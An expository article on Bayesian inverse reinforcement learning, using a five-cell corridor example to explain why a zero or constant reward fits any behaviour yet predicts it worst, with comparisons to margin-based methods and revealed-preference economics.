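# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a simplicity prior: why a reward of zero fails to explain an expert's choices

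## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does a reward of zero fit every behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an agent, such as a commuter driving to work or a mouse studied by a psychologist. The observer assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour.

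One reason to infer the reward is that people can often show a task more easily than they can specify it. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks students, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Few cyclists could write down the answer. Another reason is to predict what an agent will do when its surroundings change. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, this requires the agent's actual reward, whereas any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough for imitation.

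A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the observer sees. It is also about the simplest reward function possible, so an observer who looks for the simplest reward that fits will always choose it and learn nothing about the agent. Working through a small example helps show whether an observer who reasons with probabilities has to accept that answer.

### A corridor of five cells

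The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent acts step by step and its next *state* depends only on its current state and the *action* it chooses. Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each cell is a state, and in each one the agent can choose between two actions, Left and Right. The *transition probability* P_a(s, s') is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. In the corridor, each action has a certain outcome. For example, Right in cell 3 always leads to cell 4, and Left always leads to cell 2. Left in cell 1 and Right in cell 5 leave the agent where it is, because a wall blocks its way. The agent keeps choosing actions for ever.

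The *reward function* R assigns a number to each cell. In some papers, the reward also depends on the action or the next state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. Here γ is 0.9.

A *policy* π is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. With two actions in each of five cells, the corridor has 2^5 = 32 policies, leaving aside those that choose at random. The *value* V^π(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The *Q-value* Q^π(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a once and follows π from then on:

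Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' P_a(s, s') V^π(s')

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. The *optimal set* of a reward contains all policies that are optimal under it. For a single state, the term refers to all the actions that do best there.

Suppose the reward is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and the agent always goes Right. If it starts in cell 5, it collects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If it starts in cell 4, the same rewards begin one step later, so the total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Each further cell to the left multiplies the total by another 0.9.

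| Cell | Value of always going Right | Q-value of Left | Value of the cell that Right leads to, minus value of the cell that Left leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.56 | 5.90 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 6.56 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 9.10 | 1.00 |

In every cell, a single step Left lowers the agent's return. Always going Right is therefore the only one of the 32 policies that is optimal under this reward.

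### The inverse problem and a test for optimality

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the first version of the problem to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when an observer could recover a cost function from an optimal controller. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) raised it for machine learning, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the formulation that most later work builds on. In that formulation, the observer knows the decision process's states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not its reward. The observer also has the agent's policy or, more realistically, a finite record of its movements, and tries to find the reward by assuming that the behaviour is optimal.

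Ng and Russell began by describing all the rewards that would do. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem in this form: a policy π is optimal under R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0

In the formula, R is the column of rewards, one for each state. P_a is the table of transition probabilities for action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. In the corridor, row 3 of P_Right has a 1 in column 4 and zeros in the other columns. P_π is the same kind of table for an agent that follows π, so each state's row comes from the table for the action π picks there. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged.

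In the condition (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1)R ≥ 0, the factor (I − γP_π)^(-1)R is the column of state values, V. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so V = R + γP_πV. Rearranging gives (I − γP_π)V = R, and because γ is less than 1, the inverse exists and V = (I − γP_π)^(-1)R. The condition then becomes P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state, which means the agent can never gain by taking action a once and then going back to its policy. Oh derives the condition this way in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The policy must pick an action with the highest Q-value in each state, and since R(s) and γ are the same for every action, only the comparison of next states remains.

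The last column of the table above shows this test for the policy that always goes Right. All five entries are positive, so the reward in cell 5 passes. The same reward fails the test for the policy that always goes Left. Under that policy, an agent that starts in cell 5 collects 1 and then nothing more, so cell 5 has value 1 and the other four cells have value 0. The test fails in cells 4 and 5 because Right leads to the cell with value 1, while Left leads to a cell with value 0.

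### Zero passes the test for every policy

If R = 0, then (I − γP_π)^(-1)R is a column of zeros, so every state has value 0. Multiplying that column by (P_π − P_a) gives zeros again. The condition requires a number that is at least 0, and the result is exactly 0 for every action in every state. This result doesn't depend on π, so every policy is optimal under zero reward, including always Right, always Left, the other thirty policies and tossing a coin in each cell.

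*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Ng and Russell with first noticing that a reward of zero fits every behaviour. They used the term "degeneracy" for the general problem that the observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, and they addressed it by adding criteria favouring rewards that distinguish the observed policy from others. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the all-zero reward as the trivial case that makes inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer.

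More data of the same kind does not help. Amin and Singh let the observer run repeated experiments. In each one, the observer builds a new environment, watches the agent behave optimally in it, and discards every reward under which that behaviour would not be optimal. In the corridor, the observer could add doors, move the walls or make the floor slippery. Each experiment can eliminate rewards that earlier ones did not, but none can eliminate zero, because every policy is optimal under a reward of zero in any environment. Amin and Singh point out that an agent whose reward is zero may do anything, including what an agent with a definite goal would do. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise every zero-reward agent would therefore have to misidentify some agents that do have goals. For this reason, Amin and Singh exempt the zero-reward agent from their definition of success and accept any output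 from the algorithm in that case.

### The rewards that amount to zero

Any constant reward also fits every behaviour. If the reward is the same number c in every state, every policy collects c at each step, and every state has value c/(1 − γ). With c = 7 and γ = 0.9, that value is 70. Each row of a transition table sums to 1, so the average value of the next state is 70 under any action, and the difference in the optimality condition is 0, as it is for a reward of zero. Amin and Singh prove this algebraically by showing that, for a constant reward, the left-hand side of the condition equals γ times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. They describe a constant as "background" reward that the agent gets regardless of what it does, and they let the zero vector stand for all constants.

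If rewards depend only on the cell, constant rewards are the only ones that fit every behaviour in the corridor. An agent that is indifferent in cell 1 must value cells 1 and 2 equally, since those are the two places it can go. Indifference in cell 2 makes the values of cells 1 and 3 equal, and so on along the corridor until all five values are the same, which requires a constant reward.

For some behaviours, only a constant reward fits. One example is an agent that goes Left in cells 1, 3 and 5 and Right in cells 2 and 4. If it starts in cell 1, it keeps pushing at the wall; elsewhere it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 or between cells 4 and 5. If V(n) is the value of cell n, this policy is optimal only if V(5) ≥ V(3) ≥ V(1) ≥ V(2) ≥ V(4) ≥ V(5), so all five values are equal and the reward is constant. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*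 (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sets aside a regime in which no non-zero reward makes the observed policy optimal. But any constant reward, including a non-zero one, makes every policy optimal, so the regime should be the one in which no *non-constant* reward makes the observed policy optimal.

The class grows when the reward may depend on the whole transition, that is, on where the agent was and where it went. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and pay the agent

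γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s'. Such a reward can look very much like a goal. Let Φ be the number of the cell. A step Right from cell 3 pays 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, and a step Left pays 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. It would be natural to conclude that the agent ought to go Right. Yet over the long run the two directions pay the same. An agent that starts in cell 3 and always goes Right receives 0.6, then 0.5, and then −0.5 at every later step as it pushes against the wall. With discounting these add up to −3. An agent that always goes Left receives −1.2, then −1.1, then −0.1 for ever, and these also add up to −3.

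Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) give the general reason in *Calculus on MDPs*. If the reward has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then in the discounted sum the γΦ(s') from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) after T steps. The first term vanishes as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, which it must be because there are only five cells. The total is then −Φ(s_0), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Jenner et al. also prove the converse, that if every endless path from the same starting state has the same total reward, then the reward has this form for some bounded Φ. A constant reward c is the special case in which Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

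Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced these terms in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, as a way to add hints to a reward without changing which policies were optimal. Adding such a term changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policies keep their ranking. If the original reward is zero, all policies are tied and remain tied after the term is added.

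"Zero reward" is therefore best read as any reward under which all policies are equally good. Which rewards qualify depends on the setting. If the agent could leave the corridor and end the process, a constant reward of 1 would give it a reason to stay. If the process stopped after a fixed number of steps, the leftover term γ^TΦ(s_T) would make the return depend on the final cell. Neither happens in the endless corridor.

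### Fitting the data and predicting them

The optimality condition is a pass-or-fail test, and zero cannot fail it. Bayes' rule asks for more. The observer begins with a *prior* P(R), the probability given to each reward before seeing any behaviour. The *likelihood* P(D | R) is the probability that the data D would have turned out as they did if R were the agent's reward. The *posterior* P(R | D) is the probability of the reward once the data are in. Written for rewards, as in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rule is

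P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

The denominator is the same for every reward, so it cancels when the observer compares two of them. The ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which is the ratio of their likelihoods. The logarithm of the Bayes factor to base 2 gives the evidence in *bits*, so a factor of 2 is one bit and a factor of 32 is five bits.

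A coin toss example shows how this differs from a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a coin lands heads five times in a row, and it must be either fair or two-headed. Either coin could give this result, and no run of tosses could rule out the fair coin, since it can produce any sequence. But five heads has a probability of 1/32 with the fair coin and 1 with the two-headed coin, so the tosses supply five bits of evidence that the coin is two-headed. Someone who thought beforehand that only one coin in a thousand has two heads should still bet on the fair one. After ten heads, the odds would be about even.

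If the reward is zero everywhere, all thirty-two policies are optimal, including walking to cell 5 and staying there, whereas a reward of 1 in cell 5 makes only that policy optimal. Both rewards satisfy the optimality condition, which requires only that the observed behaviour be among the optimal policies, however many others there are. A reward can therefore fit the behaviour without predicting it.

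## How did earlier methods rule the zero reward out?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the criteria they added to the optimality test "natural heuristics". Later researchers required the reward to separate the observed policy from others by a minimum margin, or assumed from the start that some reward would do so. These rules usually exclude the zero reward, but they do so by assuming that the agent has a goal. An observer who uses them will therefore often attribute a goal to an agent that has none.

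### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Let the *gap* in a state be the expected value of the next state under the expert's action, minus the same quantity for the next best action. Ng and Russell choose the reward that maximises

(sum of the gaps over all states) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

among the rewards that satisfy the optimality condition and stay between −R_max and R_max in every state. Standard software for linear programming can find the answer. The term with λ is an L1 penalty, which charges λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and this is how Ng and Russell express a preference for simplicity. The bound is necessary because doubling a reward doubles both terms, so without it the observer could improve any positive score by scaling the reward up.

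A reward of zero has a gap of 0 in every state and a penalty of 0, so it scores 0. Any reward whose summed gap exceeds its penalty scores higher.

In the corridor, suppose again that the agent always goes Right. The five gaps then add up to 2[V(5) − V(1)], because the other values cancel. Written out in terms of the rewards, the sum is

6.88 R(5) − 2 R(1) − 1.80 R(2) − 1.62 R(3) − 1.46 R(4)

One unit of reward in cell 5 therefore adds 6.88 to the score, and one unit of *negative* reward in cell 1 adds 2. Each also adds λ to the penalty. With R_max set to 1, the best reward depends on λ as follows.

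| λ | Best reward in cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Below 1.46 | −1, −1, −1, −1, 1 |
| 1.46 to 1.62 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| 1.62 to 1.80 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1.80 to 2 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 to 6.88 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Above 6.88 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A moderate penalty leaves a single reward in cell 5, but a large enough one brings back the zero reward. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove that every problem of this kind has a threshold above which the reward is zero. They recommend searching for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. This works in the corridor. They also tested the programme on a 16 × 16 grid, with λ set to 2. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true optimal policy in 94% of the states.

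But an observer who always sets λ just below the threshold has already assumed that the agent wants something. Suppose an indifferent agent tosses a coin once for each cell of the corridor and then sticks to the resulting policy. Its actions in cells 1 to 5 imply an order between V(1) and V(2), V(1) and V(3), V(2) and V(4), V(3) and V(5), and V(4) and V(5), respectively. These comparisons link the cells in a ring, 1–2–4–5–3–1. The values must all be equal only if all five comparisons point the same way round the ring, which happens for just two of the 32 policies, the pacing policy from the previous section and its mirror image. Each of the other 30 is strictly best under some reward, so with a low enough λ the observer would attribute a goal to this agent 94% of the time.

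The programme can also make the opposite mistake. Zhu and colleagues discuss laboratory animals that pursue several subgoals in turn. There may be no single reward that explains the whole record as optimal, and the programme is then likely to return zero even though the animal always had a goal. Such a zero is a sign of conflicting goals in the record, not evidence that the animal was indifferent. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the record into stretches with one subgoal each and fit a reward to each stretch.

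### Methods that require a margin

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an algorithm that could learn a task such as driving from an expert. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit another one, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s). The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) records how much of each feature the policy collects after discounting. The algorithm keeps a list of policies and looks for the weights that put the expert ahead of all of them by the largest margin t:

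maximise t, subject to w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(π_j) + t for every listed policy π_j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights. If all the weights are zero, every policy has value 0 and the margin is 0, so any weights that give the expert a higher value than every policy on the list have a larger margin. The algorithm then works out the best policy for the new weights, adds it to the list and repeats the search. It stops when the margin is no larger than a small number ε.

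Suppose the corridor has one feature per cell, the expert starts in cell 1 and always goes Right, and the list contains only the policy of always going Left. The largest margin, 11.2, comes from weights of −0.80, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.58. Under these weights, the best policy is always going Right. Once the algorithm adds that policy to the list, the expert cannot outscore it under any weights, so the largest possible margin is 0. Zero weights also give a margin of 0, so the margin rules them out only until the algorithm has learned to match the expert.

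Abbeel and Ng can accept this because they don't claim to recover the expert's reward. They guarantee only that some policy on the final list does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, whatever its weights are. The guarantee also holds for an indifferent expert, since every policy does equally well by a reward of zero. But the algorithm still assigns weights to whatever distinguishes that expert's behavior from the policies on the list.

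*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) requires a larger margin for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. The observer assigns a loss to each alternative, for example by adding a loss for every action that the expert would not have taken. The expert's behaviour must score higher than each alternative by at least that alternative's loss, and any shortfall is penalised. The method minimises this penalty plus a penalty on ‖w‖². If each step Left adds a loss of 1, always going Left from cell 1 has a discounted loss of 10. With zero weights, the expert's behaviour scores the same as this alternative, so the shortfall is 10.

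Zero is thus permitted, but it is penalised for falling short of the required margin. Raising the penalty on ‖w‖² makes this shortfall matter less and draws the weights towards zero, though usually not all the way. Ng and Russell's penalty, which uses absolute values, does bring them to exactly zero. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that an observer with a prior belief about w could penalise distance from that belief instead of from zero. Without such a belief, zero is the default, and only the required margin pulls the weights away from it. But the observer chose the losses that set this margin, and the fact that an action would have surprised the observer is no evidence that it would have mattered to the agent.

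Requiring a margin can also fail when the expert makes mistakes, because there may be no reward that makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Maximum entropy methods avoid this problem by giving every path a probability instead of requiring a margin.

### Assuming that the expert's policy is strictly better

Komanduru and Honorio consider only *β-strictly separable* problems, in which some reward with Σ_s |R(s)| = 1 makes the expert's action better than every other action, in every state, by a margin of at least β > 0. In the corridor, the reward of 1 in cell 5 meets this condition with β = 0.73, its smallest gap. They then look for the reward with the smallest Σ_s |R(s)| that has a gap of at least 1 in every state. This requirement rules out the zero reward, whose gaps are all 0.

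This requirement can add terms to the reward that the behaviour gives no evidence for. With a reward of 1 in cell 5, the gap in cell 1 is only 0.73. The smallest reward, in total size, that brings every gap up to 1 keeps the 1 in cell 5 and adds −0.27 in cell 1. Always going Right was already the only optimal policy without the extra term, so the agent's apparent dislike of cell 1 comes entirely from the requirement.

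Komanduru and Honorio use the assumption to work out how much data an observer needs. The number of samples grows as 1/β², so it increases without limit as β approaches 0. They leave out cases where the expert's policy can at best tie with another, because a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can then make the expert's policy look strictly best or impossible to explain. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps strict separability when it derives a minimum number of samples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) also relies on a separability condition, and its simulations confirm that β strongly affects how many samples the method needs.

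In Komanduru and Honorio's analysis, however, the expert's policy is an input, and the samples are used to estimate the transition probabilities. With more samples, the observer learns more about how the corridor works, but not whether the agent cares where it ends up. The observer can't learn this from separability either, because it holds for 30 of the corridor's 32 policies, even if an indifferent agent picked the policy by tossing coins.

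### The same problem in economics

Economists who study revealed preference infer what consumers want from what they buy at different prices. Like a constant reward, a utility function that gives every basket of goods the same number is consistent with any purchases, because it makes every affordable basket a best choice.

By Afriat's theorem, the central result in this field, a finite set of prices and purchases is consistent with utility maximisation if and only if it satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003, *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*). The axiom forbids certain cycles of preference. Suppose a shopper buys two loaves for 4 euros when two apples cost 2, and the next day buys two apples for 4 euros when two loaves cost 2. Each day she passes up the cheaper basket, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other.

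A shopper with constant utility could do this without any inconsistency. Economists must exclude her for the theorem to rule out any choices, and they usually do so by assuming *local non-satiation*, which means that close to any basket there is another that the consumer strictly prefers. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) presents Afriat's work in these terms. The assumption is reasonable for most shoppers, who can usually find a use for a little more money. But it leads the economist to misjudge an indifferent shopper, either by giving her a utility function that increases with every good if her purchases happen to pass the test, or by calling her inconsistent if they fail.

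Afriat also devised an index of how close purchases come to passing. A score of 0.95 means, roughly, that each basket the shopper bought was at least as good as any basket more than 5% cheaper. The shopper with the loaves and apples scores 0.5. If an economist accepts low enough scores, every record again passes the test.

Even with non-satiation, passing a revealed preference test may not mean much. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) note that success could be a triumph for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". To tell these apart, they use a measure of predictive success that Reinhard Selten analysed in 1991. It is the share of observed cases that fit the theory (the hit rate) minus the share of all possible behaviour that the theory allows. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* raises a similar concern,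 that preferences ranking only some of the options may not determine what a person would choose.

Selten's index works well in the corridor. If the agent always goes Right, zero reward has a hit rate of 1 but allows all 32 policies, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A reward of 1 in cell 5 allows only one policy and scores 1 − 1/32, or about 0.97. The claim that the agent has some non-constant reward allows 30 policies and scores only about 0.06. Finding a reward that fits therefore deserves very little credit compared with saying in advance which reward it will be.

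### What the observer still has to set by hand

Selten's index depends on how many behaviours a theory excludes, but not on how simple the theory is. A *behaviour-copying reward* gives 1 for doing exactly what the observer saw and 0 for anything else. It allows only the observed behaviour, so it always gets the highest available score, however long and arbitrary its description. The index also gives nearly the same score to good predictions and much better ones. A theory that allows one behaviour in 32 scores 0.97, and a theory that allows one in 1,024 scores 0.999, although the second prediction is 32 times as specific.

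Ng and Russell's programme weighs simplicity against the size of the gaps, which is a poor guide to how many policies a reward rules out. A reward of 0.5 in cell 5 makes always going Right the only optimal policy, and its gaps add up to 3.44. A reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0.729 in cell 1 makes two policies optimal, because an agent in cell 1 does equally well by staying there for ever or by walking to cell 5. Yet its gaps add up to 5.42, and with λ = 1 this less specific reward gets the higher score.

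Any value of λ is also hard to defend, because its effect depends on factors unrelated to how well a reward predicts. With λ set to 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the programme returns a reward in cell 5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gaps from the same reward add up to only 3.75, so the programme returns zero. Yet the agent behaves identically in both cases, and the reward in cell 5 singles out its policy equally well. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the programme takes the whole policy as given and doesn't account for the amount of evidence behind it. None of these rules provides a way to decide whether, for example, five bits of successful prediction justify a more complicated reward. However, Ng and Russell's programme is a special case of a Bayesian method that does.

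## How does Bayes' rule score a reward, and why does zero score badly?

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) introduced the Bayesian method, which treats each of the expert's choices as evidence. The observer gives every candidate reward a probability and revises these probabilities as choices come in, rather than searching for the one reward that does best by some criterion. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's programme gives the same answer as their method if the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the policy is optimal, the prior makes large rewards exponentially less likely than small ones, and the observer reports only the most probable reward. The penalty λ then amounts to a prior belief that most states carry little reward.

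Ramachandran and Amir also compared the two methods on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. They simulated two imperfect experts, one that had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones.

A reward of zero can still be one of the candidates when the observer spreads probability over many rewards. Whether the expert's choices make zero less probable depends on how the observer calculates the probability of a choice under each reward.

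### The posterior and its assumptions

Suppose the observer has recorded n choices: action a_1 in state s_1, action a_2 in state s_2, and so on. The posterior probability of a reward R is then

P(R | D) = P(R) × P(a_1 | s_1, R) × P(a_2 | s_2, R) × … × P(a_n | s_n, R) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the posteriors of all the candidates add up to 1. P(R) is the prior. For now, let all candidates have the same prior, so that any difference between their posteriors comes from the choices.

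The formula assumes that the expert's policy is *stationary*, meaning it doesn't change with time or experience. An agent that is still learning its way around the corridor breaks this assumption, and so does one that comes to value cell 5 less.

Multiplying the probabilities also requires the choices to be independent once R is known. Ramachandran and Amir infer this from stationarity, but the inference also requires the reward to determine how likely the agent is to take each action. For example, an indifferent agent, whose reward is zero, could have a stationary policy of always turning Left in cell 3 out of habit. Its second choice there would then be perfectly predictable from its first, so the two would not be independent once R is known.

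Finally, the observer has to know the transition probabilities, but only to work out which actions are best under R. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the full likelihood, which also contains the probability of each move from one state to the next, and show that these terms cancel. If the corridor has a slippery floor and the agent tries to go Right but slides back, the slide is equally likely under every reward, so only the attempt to go Right is evidence about what the agent wants.

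### An expert who makes no mistakes

Take an expert who always picks one of the best actions and picks evenly when several are equally good. If A*(s, R) is the optimal set in state s and |A*(s, R)| is the number of actions in it, the expert likelihood of a single choice is

P(a | s, R) = 1/|A*(s, R)| if a is in A*(s, R), and 0 otherwise

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on this rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use it to describe a perfectly rational agent in a test of whether a system is pursuing a goal. Both papers also allow for mistakes, which replaces the zero in the formula with a positive number but keeps the basic comparison.

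The even split is an assumption about the agent's tie-breaking rule. An observer who knows only that two actions are equally good for the agent has no reason to expect one more than the other, and so gives each probability 1/2. If the observer knew the rule, they would use its probabilities instead.

Under this likelihood, a reward affects a record's probability only through its optimal sets. A reward of 1,000 in cell 5 makes the same actions optimal as a reward of 0.001 there, so each record has the same probability under both. Melo and Lopes suggest keeping one reward from each group that shares its optimal sets and giving it the group's combined prior. Zero can represent all constant rewards in the same way.

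### Zero is the worst of the rewards that fit

Let |A| be the number of actions available in each state, and take any reward R that fits the record, so that every observed action belongs to the optimal set of its state. That set can't contain more than |A| actions. Each observed choice therefore has a probability of 1/|A*(s_i, R)|, which is at least 1/|A|. Multiplying over the n choices gives

P(D | R) ≥ |A|^(-n)

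Under a reward of zero, every action is optimal in every state, so each choice has a probability of exactly 1/|A|:

P(D | 0) = |A|^(-n)

No reward that fits the observed choices can score lower than the zero reward. Such a reward scores the same only if it gives each of the n choices a probability of exactly 1/|A|, which requires every action to be optimal in every state where the observer saw the agent choose. If R fits and makes even one action suboptimal in any of those states, it scores higher than the zero reward.

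The Bayes factor of R over zero is the product of |A|/|A*(s_i, R)| over the observed choices. In bits, each choice adds

log₂(|A| / |A*(s_i, R)|)

Each observed action adds 0 bits to R's lead over the zero reward if all actions are optimal under R, and log₂|A| bits if only one is. The lead never shrinks as long as the agent's actions are optimal under R. If the agent takes an action that isn't, the likelihood of R drops to 0 and stays there, so the zero reward scores higher from then on.

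A reward of zero gives every record of n choices the same probability, |A|^(-n), where |A| is the number of available actions. Random guessing would predict the agent's actions with the same probability, so no behaviour can refute a zero reward or make it predict better than chance.

This follows because the probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so a reward that makes Right more likely must make Left less likely. In a state with two actions, a reward of zero gives each action a probability of 1/2, so its score is the same whichever way the agent goes. A reward that puts all the probability on Right scores twice as high as the zero reward if the agent goes Right, and scores 0 if it goes Left. The optimality test in Ng and Russell's theorem doesn't use these probabilities, so both rewards pass it when the agent goes Right.

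### Four choices in the corridor

Suppose the agent starts in cell 2 of the five-cell corridor and chooses Right in cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, pushing against the wall in cell 5. The observer considers four rewards and gives each a prior of 1/4. The table shows their posteriors after each choice.

| Reward | Before | After cell 2 | After cell 3 | After cell 4 | After cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
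| 1 in cells 4 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 1 in cell 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If the reward is in cell 1, the agent should go Left wherever it is, so its first step, Right, rules out that reward. If the reward is in cell 5, Right is the only optimal action in each of the four cells, so the record has a likelihood of 1. A reward of zero gives each step a probability of 1/2, so the record has a likelihood of 1/16.

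A reward of 1 in both cell 4 and cell 5 predicts the first three choices as well as a reward in cell 5 alone, but it predicts the push against the wall in cell 5 less well. An agent with this reward loses nothing by stepping back from cell 5 to cell 4, because it collects 1 there too and can return on the next step. Both actions are optimal in cell 5, so the push has a probability of only 1/2, and so does the whole record.

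Extending the paid region further to the left produces a series of rewards that ends in the constant reward, which is equivalent to zero.

| Cells that pay 1 | Cells where both actions are optimal | Likelihood of the four choices | Lead over zero | Number of optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 1 | 4 bits | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 3 bits | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | 4 and 5 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 4 |
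| 2 to 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1/8 | 1 bit | 8 |
| 1 to 5 | All | 1/16 | 0 bits | 32 |

An agent that is rewarded in cells 3 to 5, for example, only has to avoid leaving that region, so it must go Right in cell 3 but can take any action in cells 4 and 5. Each extension of the rewarded region makes more actions optimal and the agent's behaviour harder to predict, though all of these rewards fit the record of the expert's choices.

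A tie between actions doesn't lower a reward's likelihood if it occurs in a cell the agent never visits. A reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0.729 in cell 1 makes both actions optimal in cell 1, but the record begins in cell 2, so this reward also has a likelihood of 1. The observer would have to watch the agent in cell 1 to distinguish this reward from a reward in cell 5 alone.

Evidence against zero builds up faster when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right in an open grid of 10 × 10 cells. It starts in the bottom left corner, walks along the bottom row and then goes up the right-hand side to the top right corner, which takes 18 moves. Under zero reward, the record of these moves has a probability of 4^(-18), or 2^(-36). If the only reward is in the top right corner, moving right and moving up are equally quick from each of the first nine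 cells along the bottom, so each has a probability of 1/2. On the right-hand side, only moving up is optimal, so it has a probability of 1. The likelihood is then 2^(-9), which puts the corner reward 27 bits ahead of zero. A reward that also explained why the agent kept to the bottom row could gain another 9 bits, but it would need a longer description.

### The same result for whole policies

If the observer learns the agent's whole policy π at once, the corresponding rule is

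P(π | R) = 1/|Π*(R)| if π is in Π*(R), and 0 otherwise

where Π*(R) is the set of optimal policies, leaving aside those that choose at random. Ramachandran and Amir quote the standard theorem that connects this rule with the one for single choices: a policy is optimal if and only if it takes a best action in every state. An optimal policy therefore results from picking any member of the optimal set in each state, independently of the picks elsewhere, and |Π*(R)| is the product of |A*(s, R)| over all states. For a reward of 1 in cells 4 and 5, that is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

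Always going Right has a probability of 1 under the reward in cell 5, 1/2 under the reward in cells 4 and 5, and 1/32 under zero. The total probability is 1 for every reward and is divided among the optimal policies, so a single optimal policy gets all of it, and each policy gets less when more are optimal.

If the observer has seen the agent act in only some of the states, the likelihood is the share of optimal policies that match the observed actions. Under a zero reward, all 32 policies are optimal, and two of them go Right in cells 2, 3, 4 and 5, one for each action in cell 1. The zero reward therefore has a likelihood of 2/32 = 1/16, the same as when the choices were scored one at a time.

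The two rules differ once the agent returns to a cell. Under the rule for single choices, each further push against the wall in cell 5 halves the likelihood of the zero reward. Under the rule for policies, the agent has picked one action for cell 5 and repeats it, so further pushes carry no information and the reward in cell 5 stays four bits ahead of zero.

### How much can depend on a tie

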